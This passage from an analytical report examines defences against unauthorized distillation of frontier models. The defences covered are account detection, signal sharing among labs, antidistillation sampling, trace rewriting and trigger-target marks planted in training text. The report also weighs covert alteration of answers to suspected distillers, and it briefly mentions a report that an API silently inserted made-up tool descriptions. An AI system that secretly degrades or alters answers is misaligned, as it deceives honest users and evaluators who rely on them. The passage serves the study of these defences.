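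The provider could instead require a second sign, such as payment details shared with other flagged accounts. If this sign appeared in 90% of the fraudulent accounts and 1% of the honest ones, and was independent of the first detector's mistakes, about 21,400 fraudulent accounts and 1,000 honest ones would remain flagged. In practice, the mistakes would probably overlap. For example, a university department might pay for 200 students who all submit the same exercises in the same week, and their accounts would look both repetitive and coordinated.

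Detection also has to be fast. At the 640,000 requests a day in the June letter, a lab could collect a million answers, enough for a typical SFT set, in less than two days. At the later peak of nearly 3 million a day, it would have taken about eight hours. A task with many steps uses many requests, so a good programming dataset would take longer, but probably weeks rather than months.

Javaheri and colleagues think existing methods for analysing groups of requests mostly detect a campaign only after the fact. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, though Anthropic counted more than 13 million exchanges in it. Late detection can still limit what a lab collects next and help identify who is responsible.

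Reuters reported that defences had slowed Chinese labs by November. Even if that is right, OpenAI and Anthropic were using several defences at once, so outsiders can't tell how much detection contributed.

### Sharing signals

A lab that divides its requests among Claude, GPT and Gemini shows each provider only part of what it is doing. If the providers compare notes, they can also reduce false alarms. In the example above, the odds that a flagged account is fraudulent are 23,750 to 99,750. Suppose another company reports a sign that is ten times as common among fraudulent customers as among honest ones, and that this sign is independent of the first. The odds become

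$$\frac{23{,}750}{99{,}750}\times 10 \approx 2.4$$

which is a probability of about 70%.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta have since joined. According to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, members agreed in March 2025 to share information about threats, dangerous capabilities and weaknesses in their models. The threats include attempts to gain unauthorized access, so members can exchange information about suspected attackers and how they operate.

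The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of 16 February 2026 reports that members had shared collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, but it does not mention distillation. The Forum published its brief on distillation a week later, on the day Anthropic made its first detailed accusations. On 6 April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies had begun sharing information about distillation attempts through the Forum. Anthropic says it also shares technical indicators with cloud companies and the authorities.

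The NSA, CISA and FBI want providers to work with cloud companies, API aggregators and one another to compare activity. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all run large clouds and belong to the Forum. Grok's developer was not a member in June, although the agencies list Grok models among those that Chinese labs distilled. The Forum planned to try sharing information with AI companies outside its membership.

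The law may limit what these companies can tell each other. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's director asked Congress for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law, and said that guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. The antitrust risk is that competitors who share a list of customers to refuse could appear to have agreed not to serve them.

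Sharing can also spread mistakes. If OpenAI and Google accept Anthropic's conclusion about a customer without checking it, one false alarm could cut that customer off from Claude, GPT and Gemini. It would be safer to share evidence, such as the network addresses behind a campaign, and let each company investigate its own accounts. None of the companies has published figures on how many campaigns sharing has helped to find.

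### Making the text harder to learn from

Researchers have also tried to change a model's text so that people can still use it but a student model trained on it learns less. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that changes how the teacher picks each token. The method uses a small proxy for the student because the provider doesn't know which model a distiller will train.

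Let $\theta$ be the proxy's weights and $\ell(\theta)$ its loss on a set of reasoning tasks, where a higher loss means worse performance. Training the proxy on a token $k$ moves its weights in the direction $\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(k)$. For a small step of size $\eta$, the loss changes by about

$$\eta\,\big\langle \nabla\ell(\theta),\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(k)\big\rangle$$

If this is positive, learning the token makes the proxy worse at the tasks. Calculating it separately for every token in a vocabulary of 100,000 would be far too slow. But the same inner product also measures how fast the token's log-probability changes when the weights move in the direction $g=\nabla\ell(\theta)$. Savani and colleagues can therefore estimate it for all tokens at once by running two slightly altered copies of the proxy:

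$$\hat\Delta(k)=\frac{\log p_{\theta+\epsilon g}(k)-\log p_{\theta-\epsilon g}(k)}{2\epsilon}$$

They then choose the next token with probability

$$\frac{1}{Z}\exp\left(\frac{\log q(k)}{T}+\lambda\,\hat\Delta(k)\right)$$

where $q$ is the teacher's distribution, $T$ the temperature, $\lambda$ the strength of the defence, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. All the probabilities depend on the text so far.

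Suppose the teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, and their values of $\hat\Delta$ are −2, 3 and 0. With $T=1$ and $\lambda=0.2$, the probabilities become about 29%, 63% and 9%. The teacher now usually picks the second token, which was already likely but is bad for the proxy to learn. A token with an original probability of 1 in 10,000 would remain very unlikely, even with a $\hat\Delta$ of 3.

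Savani and colleagues used a teacher with 7 billion weights, a Qwen proxy with 3 billion and a Llama student about the same size as the proxy. After ordinary distillation, the student scored up to 52% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. Antidistillation sampling lowered the student's score to as little as 40%, with a 4% reduction in the teacher's accuracy. Raising the teacher's sampling temperature until it lost the same amount of accuracy left the student at about 52%, so the effect did not come from randomness alone.

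Generating text this way took about twice as much computing, because the two runs of the proxy together used about as much as one run of the teacher. A smaller proxy would need less. The method can also affect users more than the teacher's accuracy would indicate. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found that it could make the trace for an English question switch to another language partway through, even though the final answer was correct.

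Hartman and Choraria (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, try to avoid such visible damage. They remove sentences that strongly influence a model's later reasoning but repeat something found elsewhere in the trace. In tests of knowledge and mathematics, students learned less from two teachers whose traces were edited this way, while the teachers' performance held up. *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) reports that an earlier method, DOGe, also preserved the teacher's reasoning ability but reduced student performance by only 4.38%.

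The largest reported effect comes from rewriting the whole trace. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) describes using a second model to rewrite the teacher's reasoning while keeping its meaning. A language model proposed instructions for the rewriter, and the researchers scored each one by how much it lowered the accuracy of several proxy students. The best instruction reduced student accuracy by up to 61.3%, to below 20% on two mathematics tests.

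The rewriter corrected some of the teacher's mistakes, which raised the teacher's accuracy by about 3% on one test and 22% on the other. Claude probably would not benefit in the same way, because the rewriter had about 120 billion weights and the teacher only 7 billion, whereas Anthropic has few models strong enough to correct its best one. Running a second model on every answer would also cost money and take time.

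Libon and colleagues repeated the antidistillation sampling experiment with the original models, data and training settings, and found that small, realistic changes to the distiller's abilities changed their conclusion about whether the defence worked. They want researchers to state how many requests the distiller can send, how many different prompts it has and what the API allows it to do. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) also criticises most earlier studies for assuming a distiller who doesn't try to adapt. Its own method, which alters the style of the traces, still lowered students' accuracy after a program had paraphrased the text.

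These experiments mostly test ways to protect reasoning traces in mathematics, where a provider can change the steps and leave the answer alone. Programming is harder to protect. If Claude repairs a program in 30 steps, the customer needs both the commands and the code to be right, and a student model can learn from both. Nobody has published a test of whether altering a frontier model's programming output works against a lab that follows distillation with large-scale RL.

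### Marks that survive into the student

A provider can also mark its text so that it can later recognize a model trained on that text. Ma and colleagues had their rewriter insert an unusual association between a trigger and a target into 10% of the traces. A student trained on these traces learned the association, so the provider can put the trigger in questions to a suspect model and check whether the target appears in the answers.

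With five test questions, this method identified a marked Llama student with 8 billion weights every time, and never flagged the same model when it had not been distilled. It caught a smaller Llama student in 55% of trials with five questions and 99% with twenty. An older method, which replaced words with synonyms, wrongly flagged at least 76% of unmarked models in the same tests. The new marks did not reduce the teacher's accuracy, so honest customers would notice little apart from an occasional odd phrase.

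Each result comes from 100 trials. Zero false alarms in 100 trials is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, so a provider would need more tests before publicly accusing a company. *Asking Back* (2026) puts marks in how a model interacts with users, but presents the method as an aid to auditing rather than a ready-to-use defence.

Marks could supply evidence of distillation that is now missing, though they don't prevent it. A mark in Moonshot's Kimi would show that Claude's text had reached Kimi's training data, but not whether it came from Moonshot's own requests, the web or another model. If Anthropic gave each suspicious group of accounts its own mark, it could in principle tell these routes apart.

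### Altering answers in secret

The NSA, CISA and FBI tell American companies to "subtly alter responses for suspected malicious distillation attempts". They do not explicitly say to hide the changes from customers, but the advice makes little sense if customers are told. Some covert changes were already in use. According to Libon and colleagues, leaked source code for Claude Code showed that Anthropic's API silently added descriptions of made-up tools to the instructions in some sessions.

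Secretly altering a model's answers has an advantage over closing accounts. Anthropic says that when it bans one account in a reseller's network, a new one replaces it, and the operator also learns from the ban that Anthropic has noticed. Altered answers could spoil a training run, and even the possibility would force labs to spend more time checking text they had bought.

But the detector's mistakes now matter much more. With the 1% false-alarm rate in the earlier example, a provider would secretly give worse answers to about 100,000 honest customers, roughly four for every distilling account it caught. If each sent 26 requests a day and the alterations made another 4% of the answers wrong, they would receive more than 100,000 additional wrong answers a day. A customer whose account is closed can appeal or buy from someone else, but one who doesn't know about the alterations may put the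 faulty code into a product or rely on a wrong summary of a medical study.

False alarms would probably affect independent evaluators, whose results others rely on, because they send thousands of similar, difficult prompts and save every answer, much as distillers do. If a provider altered the answers it gave them, their published tests would understate the model's abilities, including dangerous ones. Resellers' ordinary customers could also get bad answers if a distiller used the same accounts. If a Chinese lab published a model trained on the altered text, American companies that build on that model could inherit its faults.

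The objection is much weaker if the provider changes only the visible reasoning and keeps the answer correct. The provider could also disclose in its terms that it may do this to suspicious accounts, and let customers who prove their identity opt out. Distillers would learn that the defence exists, but the agencies have already told them that, and they still wouldn't know which text the provider had changed. For answers that customers act on, closing the account or asking for identification seems better than secretly making the answers worse.

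### Offering the best models only in the developer's own products

A developer that considers distillation an extreme risk could stop selling its best models through an API and offer them only inside its own products, such as a chat app or a programming tool. It could then control the software, limit how fast people use it and show less of the model's intermediate work. Other companies could no longer build the model into their own products. A hospital software company, for example, would have to find another supplier or send its customers to the developer's app.

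This would not end distillation, because an app also returns text, and labs can share subscriptions to it. Lambert points out that Anthropic did not say in February whether the distillers had used the API, the chat app or Claude Code.

In Interconnects, Lambert accepts that some companies may restrict their models in this way, partly because cheap Chinese models make it harder to earn money from an API. But he calls an API "a fundamental offering" and doubts that any leading lab will risk giving it up. Competition supports his view. If Anthropic withdrew its best model, many of its business customers would move to OpenAI or Google, and Chinese labs could distill from those companies' models instead. Anthropic would bear most of the cost, and much of the benefit would depend on its rivals withdrawing their models too. After making its accusations in February, Anthropic went on to sell access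 to Fable 5 by the token.
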